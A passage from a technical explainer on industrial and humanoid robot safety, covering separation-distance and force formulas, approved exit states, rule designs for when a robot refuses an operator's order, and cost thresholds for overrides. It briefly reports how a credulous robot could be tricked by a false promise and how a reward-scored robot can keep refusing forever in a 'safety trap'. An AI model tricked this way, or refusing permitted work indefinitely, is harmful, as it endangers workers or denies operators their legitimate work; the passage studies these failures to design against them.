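- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
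- Z is the allowance for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so v_h multiplies the sum of the two times. The robot moves at full speed only during the reaction time, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The reaction time is 0.1 s, the stopping time 0.3 s and the stopping distance 0.15 m. The intrusion allowance is 0.2 m and the measurement error 0.1 m.

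S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking. If the person ran at 3 m/s, the required distance would be 1.75 m, so the accuracy of the result depends on the assumption about how people move.

A faster robot takes longer to stop and travels farther while stopping. If the brakes slow the arm at a constant rate, doubling its speed doubles the stopping time and quadruples the stopping distance. For this robot, the formula becomes S = 0.46 + 0.58v + 0.15v², where v is the robot's speed in metres per second.

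| Robot speed | Stopping time | Stopping distance | Minimum distance S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.01 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.04 m | 0.79 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.19 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.60 m | 2.22 m |

Raising the arm's speed from 1 m/s to 2 m/s adds more than a metre to the required distance on every side, which may be more floor space than a factory has available. A robot that slows down as someone approaches doesn't need the full distance all the time. With a person 1.5 m away, the arm in this example could still move at 1.0 m/s, and at 0.8 m it could move at 0.5 m/s. This is still a fixed stop, even though the robot adjusts its speed continuously, because the measured distance alone determines the speed limit.

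Judgement also increases the distance S that the formula requires. Suppose software needs time to decide whether a shape is a person, which raises the reaction time from 0.1 s to 0.3 s. With the robot moving at 1.0 m/s, it and the person close another 0.52 m in the extra 0.2 s, so S grows from 1.19 m to 1.71 m. A scanner that reacts to any object can sit closer to the robot, but it will also stop the robot for a passing trolley.

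A robot's stopping time and distance depend on the load, the arm's reach and the state of the brakes. An arm carrying a heavy part at full stretch takes longer to stop than an empty one held close to its base. The ISO standard therefore includes a method for measuring both values, along with safety functions that limit them. If an integrator measures the stopping distance with an empty gripper and the factory later picks up a 20 kg part, the minimum distance will be too short, and the control panel may not show the problem.

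### Force and pressure limits for robots that touch people

Some robots work so close to people that contact can't always be avoided. The designer then has to make sure that contact does not injure anyone, which is called power and force limiting. The arm measures the load on its joints and triggers a protective stop when the load is unexpected.

The limits on force and pressure depend on whether the person can move away. In a transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to give way, such as a shoulder or an upper arm. In a quasi-static contact, it clamps a body part, such as a hand, against something solid. Force matters most when a broad, padded surface makes contact, and pressure matters most when an edge does. A force of 100 N spread over 10 cm² produces a pressure of 10 N/cm², but the same force from a sheet-metal edge on 0.1 cm² of skin produces 1,000 N/cm². The robot's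 force sensor reads the same value in both cases, so the designer also has to consider the shape of the tool and the workpiece.

In a transient contact, the force depends largely on speed. A simple model treats the body as a spring that the moving arm compresses. The peak force is F = v√(μk), where v is the speed at contact, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is an effective mass that combines the arm and the body part. With an invented stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 4 kg, the peak is about 79 N at 0.25 m/s and 316 N at 1.0 m/s. Because the peak force is proportional to speed, the designer can calculate a speed limit from a force limit.

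Speed matters less once the arm has clamped a hand, because the motors can keep pressing after the arm stops moving. The robot must also limit the motor force and free the hand.

### When standing still is not the safe state

If a protective stop locks the brakes while the arm is clamping someone's hand, the force stays on until someone moves the arm. A better fixed stop backs the arm off a few centimetres along the path it has just taken, as in the reversing software that NIOSH researchers suggested in 1986. That path was clear a moment earlier, so a short, slow reversal is unlikely to hit anyone else, but a longer one might hit someone who has stepped in behind the arm.

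The reversal needs working motors, so people also need a way to free someone when the motors have no power. ISO's requirements for movement without drive power cover both the robot's design and its instruction handbook. Usually a person releases the brakes and pushes the arm by hand. But releasing the brake on a raised joint can let the arm drop onto the person underneath, so the instructions need to specify which joint to release first and what should support the arm.

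A stop can be dangerous if it makes the gripper release a suspended load. For example, a robot that lifts a windscreen with suction cups will drop it if the emergency stop also switches off the vacuum pump. The designer can prevent this with a valve that seals the vacuum or, for other loads, a gripper held shut by springs, since both hold the part without power. IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218 now also requires a normal stop, for uses such as ending a shift, which should not release the load unintentionally. This gives an alternative to operators who press the emergency stop simply to finish work.

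Part 1 does not cover hazards from handling molten metal, acids or radiating materials, or from use in nuclear environments. Designers must therefore use a separate risk assessment to justify having a robot complete an action before halting, such as tipping a foundry ladle upright or putting down a half-cut piece in a sealed radioactive room.

### Balancing robots and the planned ISO 25785-1

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a welding arm, but it makes a two-legged humanoid robot fall, because the robot needs power to stand. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and that a safety engineer warned that one could fall over and crush someone. Makers of humanoids told the newspaper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, though few of the robots work close to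 people yet.

Limiting the robot's walking speed does not remove this hazard. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in Beijing Daily (北京日报). But a rigid pole 1.7 m tall that topples from upright hits the floor with its tip moving at about 7 m/s, whatever its speed beforehand. A humanoid can bend, so it may land more gently. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 176-pound robot to try to regain its balance if a knee joint stops responding, and to collapse onto itself if that fails, according to the company's founder.

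A protective stop for a humanoid therefore has to keep the motors running while the robot stands still, crouches or sits down. This makes the balance controller part of the safety function, because its failure could drop the robot onto someone. PL d would allow it at most one dangerous failure per million hours on average. That is much harder to show for software that adjusts dozens of joints many times a second than for a switch and a brake.

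It also makes the stop harder to keep separate from the rest of the robot. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told Mint that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. A safety controller does need to know what the legs are doing to choose between crouching and standing still. But the more it relies on information from the functional software, the more ways an error in that software can disable the stop. A cautious design would let the safety controller measure the joint angles and the robot's tilt with its own sensors, and use data from the functional software only to stop earlier.

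No ISO standard yet covers mobile factory robots that balance actively. According to the proposal for a new standard, quoted by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, still several stages from publication. ZDNet Korea reported that Carole Franklin, A3's director of standards, said in early 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were involved and that the aim was to publish in about May 2028. This first part covers only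 the robots, and a second part will cover building them into workplaces.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Until the new standard appears, the most dependable fixed stop for a humanoid is probably to keep people out of its reach. The American company Agility does something like this at an auto-parts factory, where its robots work inside a Plexiglas cage. Without a cage, the minimum distance should be the result of the separation formula plus the length of a falling robot with its arms stretched out.

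### Exit states approved in advance

A robot that has clamped someone's hand, is holding up a load or is balancing needs a stop that depends on what it was doing when the stop began. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, proposes that engineers define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance, meaning the conditions a robot should end up in if someone withdraws its authority to continue. Gill-Lakhowal argues that a physical action, unlike many computer operations, can't simply be cancelled halfway, because stopping in the middle may create a new risk.

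Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. When a supervisor cancels a job that is safe, as may happen, the robot has time to put its load down. It doesn't have that time when someone walks through a light curtain. An engineer might write the following exits for a robot that lifts a gearbox into a frame.

| Stage of the task | A supervisor cancels the job | Someone crosses the light curtain | The arm clamps a hand |
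|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the gearbox | Stop | Stop | Back off 3 cm, then stop |
| Carrying the gearbox | Lower it onto the nearest stand, then stop | Stop and keep the gripper shut | Back off 3 cm with the gripper shut, then stop |
| Gearbox halfway into the frame | Finish inserting it, then stop | Stop and keep the gripper shut | Back off 3 cm with the gripper shut, then stop |

Two of these events can happen at once, so the engineer must also rank them. Otherwise, a robot that is lowering a gearbox when someone walks underneath would have two conflicting instructions. A clamped hand should come before the light curtain, and the light curtain before a cancelled job. With this ranking, all nine exits remain fixed stops, and the robot needs no judgement to choose between them.

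Some factories already have part of such a table. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions that valves take when they lose power, and two standards that define states, PackML for packaging machines and ISA-88 for batch processes. Engineers should check whether these cover every stage of the robot's task, and record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

The proposal is new and has no results from a working factory, but its basic idea fits well with how fixed stops already work. Its main drawback is lower reliability. Lowering a gearbox onto a stand requires working motors, a working position sensor and an empty stand, whereas locking the brakes requires almost nothing. If people depend on an exit movement for their safety, that movement is a safety function and has to meet its own performance level. Where the designer has a choice, it is usually better to change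 the hardware so that standing still is safe, for example with a gripper that holds its load without power, than to build a longer sequence of movements that has to work in an emergency.

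## Writing the test a robot applies before it refuses an order

Somebody has to write the rule by which the welding robot starts when a jacket lies behind the fixture but refuses when a worker is crouching there. The Tufts robot of 2015 is a useful first example because its programmers published the rules that made it refuse.

### Five questions about an order

Briggs and Scheutz began with research on conversation, which separates understanding a request from agreeing to it. Someone who hears "Could you deliver the package?" may understand perfectly and still say no. They listed five questions that a robot should answer before it accepts an order:

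1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it?
3. Goal priority and timing: can the robot do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does the robot's role oblige it to do this?
5. Permissibility: would doing it break a principle the robot must keep?

In the welding cell, a start order fails the knowledge check if nobody has loaded the program for a new car model. It fails the capacity check if a motor is broken, and the timing check if the robot is still cleaning its welding gun. Ordinary machines already report faults like these.

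The questions about role and permissibility are less familiar. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of robots that get them wrong. One follows a stranger down the street because he told it to. Another is supposed to stay in the common area of a care home but leaves because a resident wants help in her room. A third works for a contractor who asks for one more plank, and it tears one off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask for a plank, but his order didn't give the robot permission to take someone else's.

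In Briggs and Scheutz's system, one rule combines obligation and permissibility:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result someone wants, such as the robot standing one metre further forward. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to bring φ about and not permitted to leave it undone.

The robot's obligations depend on the roles of those giving it orders. A person in what Briggs and Scheutz call the supervisor role obliges the robot to pursue any goal that person wants, except goals reserved for administrators, which only a person in the administrator role can oblige it to pursue. Under these rules as written, an administrator who also gives everyday orders needs both roles. In the welding cell, the operator would be a supervisor and could start a cycle, while only an administrator could change the area that the scanner covers. The line's computer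 would also need a role, or the robot would have no obligation to act on the computer's start signals.

The Tufts robot may decline an order under a single principle, that any agent may leave an unsafe goal undone. A goal is unsafe if it could possibly harm any agent, including the robot. Read literally, this would stop every industrial robot, as would Asimov's First Law if any chance of harm counted. The Tufts robot avoids the problem by counting only the harms that its programmers described in further rules. The rule for edges was that moving forward one metre may harm the robot if there is no support ahead and it knows of no exception. The robot will therefore walk into a hazard that its programmers did not list.

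The robot also obeys when it lacks information, because it declines an order only if it can derive permission to do so from its stored facts. This default may suit a small robot on a table, but a welding arm should have the opposite default and refuse to start unless it has evidence that the cell is empty.

### What changes when someone promises to catch the robot

In the demonstration, the person ordered the robot three times, in the same words, to walk forward. The robot had different facts stored each time.

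| Order to walk forward | Facts the robot has stored | May it decline? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about the edge | No | It adopts the goal, its sonar finds no support ahead, and the goal fails |
| Second | No support ahead | Yes, because moving may harm it | It does not adopt the goal |
| Third, after the promise | No support ahead, and an exception | No | It adopts the goal and walks off the edge |

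The robot's first refusal did not depend on the question about permissibility. The robot had already accepted the goal and started its walking script, and only that script switched on the sonar. This did no harm on the table because the script read the sonar before the robot took a step. In a welding cell, the programmer must make sure every check is complete before the arm moves.

Briggs and Scheutz trace both refusals through their rules, but they don't trace the promise "I will catch you", so its effect has to be inferred from the rule about edges. That rule applies only if the robot knows of no exception, and the promise supplies one. The robot is still at the edge, with the same sonar reading and the same obligation to the person, but it can no longer conclude that moving may harm it. It therefore can't conclude that the goal is unsafe or that it may decline, and the rule for adopting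 goals makes it walk. The walking script must also take the exception into account, or the sonar reading would make the goal fail again. The published rules don't include this step.

None of the rules makes the robot check whether the promise is true, for example whether the person is close enough to catch it and has their hands free. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Briggs and Scheutz called their robot credulous and said that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table. They also warned that a disgruntled employee who knew the limits of a mobile industrial robot's sensors could trick it into causing havoc in a factory, and might even make it look like a malfunction.

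Honest mistakes are probably a more common problem. An operator who tells the welding robot "it's only a jacket" may sincerely believe it. His assurance is also worse evidence than the promise at the table, because he is describing a floor he can't see rather than something he is about to do himself. If he is wrong, another man would be hurt, while a failure at the table would harm only the robot. The worker behind the fixture also hasn't consented to anything, and Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz later proposed consent as a research topic in its own right for human-robot interaction in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*.

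A factory can still allow exceptions, but the robot should be able to verify them. For example, the integrator could install a button behind the fixture, where anyone who presses it can see the hidden floor. The exception should also expire. The published Tufts rules don't remove an exception once the robot has it, so the robot might walk off the same edge an hour later when nobody is there.

### What guide dogs add to the test

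The Tufts rules judge an order without considering why the person gave it. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed a test that does consider this, based on the training of guide dogs. A blind handler says "hop up" to make a stalled dog move on. The dog learns to ignore the command if obeying it looks dangerous, for example because a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Mirsky and Stone divide it into five steps for a robot:

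1. Standing goals: the robot knows what it must always protect, such as the handler's safety.
2. Current order: it works out what the handler wants now.
3. Inferred plan: it works out how the handler expects to get it.
4. Consistency check: it compares the order and the plan with the standing goals.
5. Mediation: it decides how to deal with any conflict, for example by waiting, suggesting another way or ignoring the order.

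At a road crossing, the robot's standing goal is the handler's safety and its current order is to move forward. If the robot infers that the handler wants to reach a shop on the other side, it can lead her to a safer crossing, but without that inference it could only stand still.

Inferring a plan also lets a robot object earlier. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe but is on a route to a crossing the handler can't manage. A robot that judges one order at a time would not object to the turn.

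Something similar could happen in a factory. Suppose a stand can hold 300 kg, and an operator orders a robot to move six 80 kg gearboxes from a conveyor onto it, with a separate order for each. A robot that judges each order separately objects only to the fourth, when the stand already holds 240 kg. If the robot infers from the first order that the operator wants to clear all six gearboxes off the conveyor, it can object before moving any.

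To infer a plan, the robot needs a model of what people want and know, and this model can be wrong. Mirsky and Stone wrote in 2021 that existing methods were fast enough for closed settings with predefined options, but not yet ready for open ones. A robot cell is close to a closed setting, which helps, but the same actions can still fit several plans.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a care-home robot whose test for refusing orders can go wrong. In its example, a resident with breathing problems asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag. The robot offers him chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke, and it refuses. But its model contains only three ways to relax: gum, meditation and cigarettes. Paster and colleagues point out that he might want the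 phone in his bag. They also admit that their method assumes the person and the robot share the same goals, and that it gives no guidance for several users who want different things. That lack of guidance matters in a factory, where an operator, a supervisor and a maintenance worker may want different things from the same robot.

A robot can resolve an ambiguity by asking. Mirsky and Stone would have the robot seek clarification before it disobeys, and Briggs and colleagues also suggest that an uncertain robot ask questions or seek more evidence. Asking works well if the person knows the answer, as when an operator tells the robot which of two doors he wants welded first. But if the robot asks him whether the cell is empty, it gets another assurance it can't verify.

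I don't think the welding robot needs to infer plans to judge a start order. The operator obviously wants to weld the next car body, and knowing this doesn't help the robot find out whether someone is behind the fixture. The standing goal, the consistency check and the mediation are more useful. A factory's rule also has to cover how a robot should carry out a refusal and what should happen afterwards. The five steps give little guidance on either, as Mirsky and Stone acknowledged when they compared their model with a broader one in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021).

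The welding robot needs only modest judgement. Mirsky ranks artificial agents on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. Her example of level 0 is a factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence even if a part is missing. Such an arm can't intentionally disobey. A robot that can recognise when to ignore a person's input is at level 2, along with a guide dog that refuses to cross a road. With a refusal rule, the welding robot would be at level 2 for start orders and at level 0 for everything else.

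### When to run the checks

Checking every order takes time and creates more chances for error. Suppose the welding robot receives one start order a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. If its software needs 0.3 seconds to classify a camera image, checking every order takes about two and a half minutes a shift. If the software also mistakes an empty floor for a person once in 1,000 images, the robot will needlessly override an order about once every two shifts.

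*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) covers both the sequence of the checks and when to run them. It is a position paper, so it offers designs but no test results. The robot first checks whether the order is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether it is efficient. An order fails the efficiency check if the robot has something more important to do or another robot is already due to do the job. Slavkovik and colleagues say that Briggs and Scheutz left out the robot's own schedule. This criticism is a little unfair, because one of Briggs and Scheutz's five questions concerns timing, although none of their formal rules covers it.

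Checking feasibility first saves the robot from assessing the safety of a task it can't do. But Slavkovik and colleagues allow the robot to discover that a task isn't feasible by trying it and failing. An industrial robot shouldn't do this, because the attempt could injure someone. It should judge feasibility from stored data, such as whether a program is loaded and the clamps are shut, and leave any test that needs movement until after the safety check.

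Slavkovik and colleagues then describe three ways to decide which orders to question. The simplest is a fixed list of contexts, tasks or users whose orders the robot always refuses. A list is easy to explain and test, but they call it "not very robust". In the welding cell, a rule on the list might be to refuse a start if the gate has opened and nobody has pressed reset. That rule would not protect the worker behind the fixture, because somebody did press reset. It would also not protect a person who climbed over the fence, as Kenji Urada did.

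The robot could instead run its checks when some measurement crosses a threshold. Slavkovik and colleagues give the examples of a low battery and an order that interrupts an ongoing task. This saves time, but dangers below the threshold go unchecked, so someone has to choose the threshold carefully. They also suggest that the robot could adjust its priorities with experience. A driverless car, for example, might stop handing control to human drivers at night after they have had too many night-time accidents. In a factory, workers would find such a robot hard to predict, because it could refuse an order on Tuesday that it had accepted on Monday, even though nobody had changed its program.

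In the third design, the robot learns which orders are suspect by running the full checks on a random sample and looking for patterns in the ones it should refuse. This might work for frequent, minor problems, but it is a poor way to learn about rare and deadly ones. Suppose the welding robot checks 5% of its start orders, and a person is in the cell for one order in 10,000. On average, it would check an order with a person in the cell once every 200,000 start orders, which is more than four months of continuous production. In that time, the arm would start 19 times with someone inside, and the robot would have only one example to learn from.

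A threshold is the best choice for the welding cell. The scanner runs continuously, so its reading is ready when a start order arrives. The slower image software only has to run if the scanner registers an object.

### Writing the rule so that it has one meaning

A rule that seems clear to its author may be ambiguous to a programmer. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) write rules in a structured form close to ordinary language. A rule takes the form IF a condition holds, THEN the robot must do something, UNLESS an exception applies, IN WHICH CASE it does something else. The rule's author can add a deadline with WITHIN and a fallback with OTHERWISE. If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority.

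De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine such rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Under one of them, the robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages him instead. If it has already encouraged him, it asks how he is, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Separate software enforced the rules while the robot was running, in simulation and on a real robot, with negligible delay. They say that the robot's basic logic should handle severe physical problems, outside these rules.

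A rule with two "unless" clauses can be ambiguous. Suppose an engineer writes that the welding robot must refuse to start if there is an object behind the fixture, unless the camera identifies it as harmless, unless the image is too dark. The last clause probably means that the robot must refuse when the image is too dark, even if the camera identifies the object as harmless. But a programmer could read it as a second exception to the refusal, in which case the robot starts because the image is too dark.

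*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends replacing "unless" with an explicit chain of IF, THEN and ELSE. In its example, a user tells a care robot to open the curtains. If the user is dressed, the robot opens them. Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, it leaves them closed. Otherwise, it opens them. Every situation leads to exactly one action, and a person can check the result by reading down the list.

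### A refusal rule for the welding cell

The rule below uses a chain of this kind. It assumes that a scanner and a camera cover the floor behind the fixture, and that there is a green button in that area. The robot goes through the numbered lines in order and acts on the first one that applies. The gate switch, the restart interlock and the emergency stop work as before, and the rule can't cancel any of them.

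| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any order to start a cycle, from a person or from the line's computer |
| Evidence, line 1 | If the scanner reports a fault, refuse |
| Evidence, line 2 | Otherwise, if the scanner finds the hidden floor empty, start |
| Evidence, line 3 | Otherwise, if the image software identifies every object there as an item on an approved list, and nothing has moved for ten seconds, start |
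| Evidence, line 4 | Otherwise, if someone has just inspected the floor, start |
| Evidence, line 5 | Otherwise, refuse |
| What the robot does instead | It keeps its brakes on, cancels the order and sounds a horn inside the cell |
| What the panel says | "Start refused. Object behind fixture, left side. Check the floor and press the green button there." |
| When the refusal ends | When line 2, 3 or 4 applies and someone gives a new start order |

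An inspection counts only if the person presses the green button, leaves the cell and shuts the gate within 30 seconds, and the scanner registers no change after that. It is valid for one start.

Line 3 is the only one where the robot must judge what it has detected. It is also the most dangerous, because it lets the arm start even though something is there. If the image software is wrong, the arm may kill someone, so line 3 is a safety function and has to meet the required performance level. The software's confidence threshold is a separate decision. A factory that can't show the software is reliable enough should delete line 3. The rule would then be a fixed stop, and the robot would start only if the floor was empty or someone had inspected it.

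The robot cancels the refused order because postponing it would be dangerous. Suppose it kept the order in memory until the floor was clear. When the worker stood up and walked out from behind the fixture, the scanner would find the hidden floor empty, and the arm would start while he was still on his way to the gate.

A robot that should not follow an order as given can sometimes do better by replanning than by stopping. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested both options in a simulation of five drones, each with a destination to reach on a grid with ten hazard zones. Drones that ignored the zones reached 2 to 3 of the five destinations on average and were caught in a zone 4 to 6 times per run. Drones that stopped when their route was blocked and waited for a new order reached 2 to 2.5 destinations, while drones that looked for another route reached 4 to 4.5. The drones that stopped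 or replanned never entered a zone, though the simulation made this easier by never placing a new zone on top of a drone.

This is a good reason to let a mobile robot take another aisle if its usual one is blocked. It doesn't apply to the welding arm, because any other movement could also hit the worker. The simulation also makes stopping look worse than it would be in a factory. The stopped drones gave up their destinations, whereas a factory operator can deal with the cause of a refusal and restart the robot.

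The message on the panel should help him do that. In an example from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot refuses a supervisor's request to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity, but offers to fetch a dolly. The welding robot can't remove the object behind the fixture, but it can tell the operator where the object is and what to do next. It can also give a true reason, because the rule is explicit. Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot that has learned its principles only implicitly, from examples, can't refer to them to justify a refusal.

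### Why a refusal needs an end

Without line 4, a single unfamiliar object could stop the production line indefinitely. The robot would refuse to start for as long as the object was there, however many times the operator pressed start.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this problem mathematically as a game in which a person proposes an action and a robot obeys or refuses. The person can tell which actions reach the goal, but only the robot can tell which of the other actions are harmful. The person scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The robot scores +1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing a harmless one. A refusal leaves the situation unchanged.

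A safety trap is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the same set. In a safety trap, the robot can prevent harm forever, but the person never gets what she wants. The robot's score keeps rising because it earns a point each time she proposes something harmful. A factory that measured its robot by the number of dangerous orders it refused would also reward it for preventing harm without ever reaching the goal.

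Hornig and Mirsky prove that if the goal can be reached from the starting situation, two players who play optimally will reach it in a finite number of steps. But the proof assumes that the robot always recognises harm and that the surroundings don't change, and neither is true in a factory. A rule for a real robot should therefore include an action that gets people out of the trap. In the welding cell, this action is the inspection, which doesn't overrule the robot because the person supplies the evidence the rule requires. An operator who wanted to start without inspecting would have to overrule the robot, which Slavkovik and colleagues would not allow when other people are at risk.

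The inspection can't end a refusal under line 1, however, because a faulty scanner can't confirm that nobody entered after the inspector left. Someone has to repair the scanner first, which may take hours, so the factory should keep a spare.

### One order the rule handles well and one it gets wrong

In the original case, the worker is crouching behind the fixture, the gate is shut and someone has pressed reset. The operator believes the worker has gone to lunch and presses start. The scanner is working, so line 1 doesn't apply, and it detects an object about 90 cm long, so line 2 doesn't apply either. The image software finds no match on the approved list and nobody has pressed the green button, so the robot refuses under line 5.

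The horn warns the worker, who gets up and leaves through the gate. Someone shuts the gate and presses reset, the scanner shows an empty floor, and the operator presses start again. The refusal has delayed the start by perhaps a minute. The operator's belief about lunch made no difference, because no line of the test uses his word as evidence.

Now suppose workers often leave a solid-sided parts trolley behind the fixture, and the factory has put it on the approved list to avoid needless overrides. A worker kneels behind the trolley to read the label on a clamp. The trolley hides him from the scanner and the camera. The operator presses start. The image software correctly identifies the only visible object as a trolley, and nothing has moved for ten seconds. Line 3 applies, so the arm starts with the worker in its path.

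The error is in the rule's assumption that nobody is there if every visible object is harmless. The image software made no mistake, so more accurate software would not have helped.

Engineers can look for such errors before they install a rule. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a set of rules for conflicts, redundant rules, rules that prevent the robot from doing its job, and gaps that allow harm. In a preliminary study, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, a safety analyst and two engineers, wrote 233 rules with an earlier version. The tool helped find 40 faults. In one example, a rule to call the emergency services when a smoke alarm sounded conflicted with a rule against calling them for a person on the floor who had not consented.

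To find a gap in the rules, the author describes an outcome that must never happen, and the tool looks for a situation in which the robot obeys every rule and the outcome happens anyway. For the welding cell, that outcome would be the arm starting while a person is behind the fixture. But if the author treats "a person is present" and "the sensors show a person" as one fact instead of two, the tool will miss the case of the trolley and report no gap.

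The simplest correction is to limit the approved list to things too small or too flat to hide anyone, such as a glove or a jacket lying flat on the floor. The trolley would then cause a refusal every time someone left it there. If this happened four times a shift and each inspection took two minutes, the line would lose eight minutes, and workers might start pressing the green button without looking. Painting a parking space for the trolley outside the fence would be better.

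## Setting how sure the robot must be before it overrides

Line 3 of the welding cell's refusal rule lets the arm start if image software identifies every object behind the fixture as harmless. The software's identifications are never completely certain, so someone has to set a minimum confidence level. The same is true of any override that relies on uncertain evidence.

### Comparing the cost of an injury with the cost of a stop

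Suppose an order has a probability p of injuring someone, an injury costs L and a stop costs S. If the robot carries out the order, the expected cost is p × L. If it stops, the cost is S. The robot should therefore override the order when

p × L > S, which is the same as p > S / L.

The threshold is the ratio S / L. For example, if an injury counts as €2 million and a stop costs €2,000 in lost production, the threshold is 2,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.1%. The robot should then refuse any order with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. If starting the arm would certainly injure a person behind the fixture, the image software must give at least a 99.9% probability that the object there isn't a person. The software's score is often not a true probability, so engineers need to check how often the software is wrong at each score.

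Medical theorists recommend the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic formula, under which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient, and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For the robot, B is the €1,998,000 that a justified stop saves and H is the €2,000 that a needless stop wastes, so the threshold is again 0.1%.

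The €2 million figure is the cost of a death or a permanent disability. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the average cost of a workplace injury at only £10,000, but a robot arm moving at working speed can kill. For a weak robot that could cause at most a €10,000 injury, the threshold would be 20%.

Every threshold implies a price for an injury, though some engineers may object to setting one. If a stop costs €2,000 and the robot stops only when harm is more likely than not, its programmer has in effect valued an injury at €4,000.

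Designers who train a robot with rewards also set a threshold, perhaps without noticing. In the version of their game meant for training, Hornig and Mirsky keep the scores of +1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing a harmless one, and add −1 for carrying out a harmful one. Their robot doesn't have to guess which actions are harmful. If a robot did have to guess, and an action had probability p of being harmful, it would score 2p − 1 on average by refusing and −p by obeying, so it would learn to refuse only if p was above one third. To lower that threshold to 0.1%, the designer would have to raise the penalty for carrying out a harmful action from 1 to 998.

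British law gives a reason to set the threshold lower than the plain ratio. A 1949 judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, allows an employer to leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. HSE has no formula for this and judges each case separately, but as a rule of thumb its nuclear inspectors start from the view that employers should take a precaution for workers even if it costs up to three times its benefit. A factor of three lowers the threshold in the example from 0.1% to about 0.03%.

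### Why most justified stops are needless

The probability p depends on how often orders are dangerous in the first place, as well as on the detector. Suppose that one order in 10 million would injure someone, that the detector catches 99% of these, and that it gives a false alarm on one safe order in 100,000. In 10 million orders, there will be about 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones. The chance of harm after an alarm is therefore

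0.99 / (0.99 + 100) = 0.98%.

This is almost ten times the threshold, so the robot should stop, even though about 99 of every 100 stops will be needless overrides.

If the detector instead gives a false alarm on one safe order in 1,000, there will be 10,000 false alarms, and the chance of harm after an alarm falls to about 0.01%. Stopping is then wrong, because each stop costs €2,000 and prevents about €200 of harm on average. The table shows the total costs for 10 million orders if the robot stops at every alarm.

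| False alarms on safe orders | Needless stops | Chance of harm after an alarm | Cost of stops and missed injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | No alarms | €2.0 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.98% | €0.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% | €2.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | €20.0 million |

With one false alarm in 10,000 orders, the factory roughly breaks even. With one in 1,000, it would be ten times worse off than with no detector, even before counting the workers who start to bypass a robot that keeps stopping for no reason. A robot that receives one start order a minute for 6,000 hours a year takes about 28 years to reach 10 million orders. The best detector in the table would stop it needlessly three or four times a year, and the worst about once a day.

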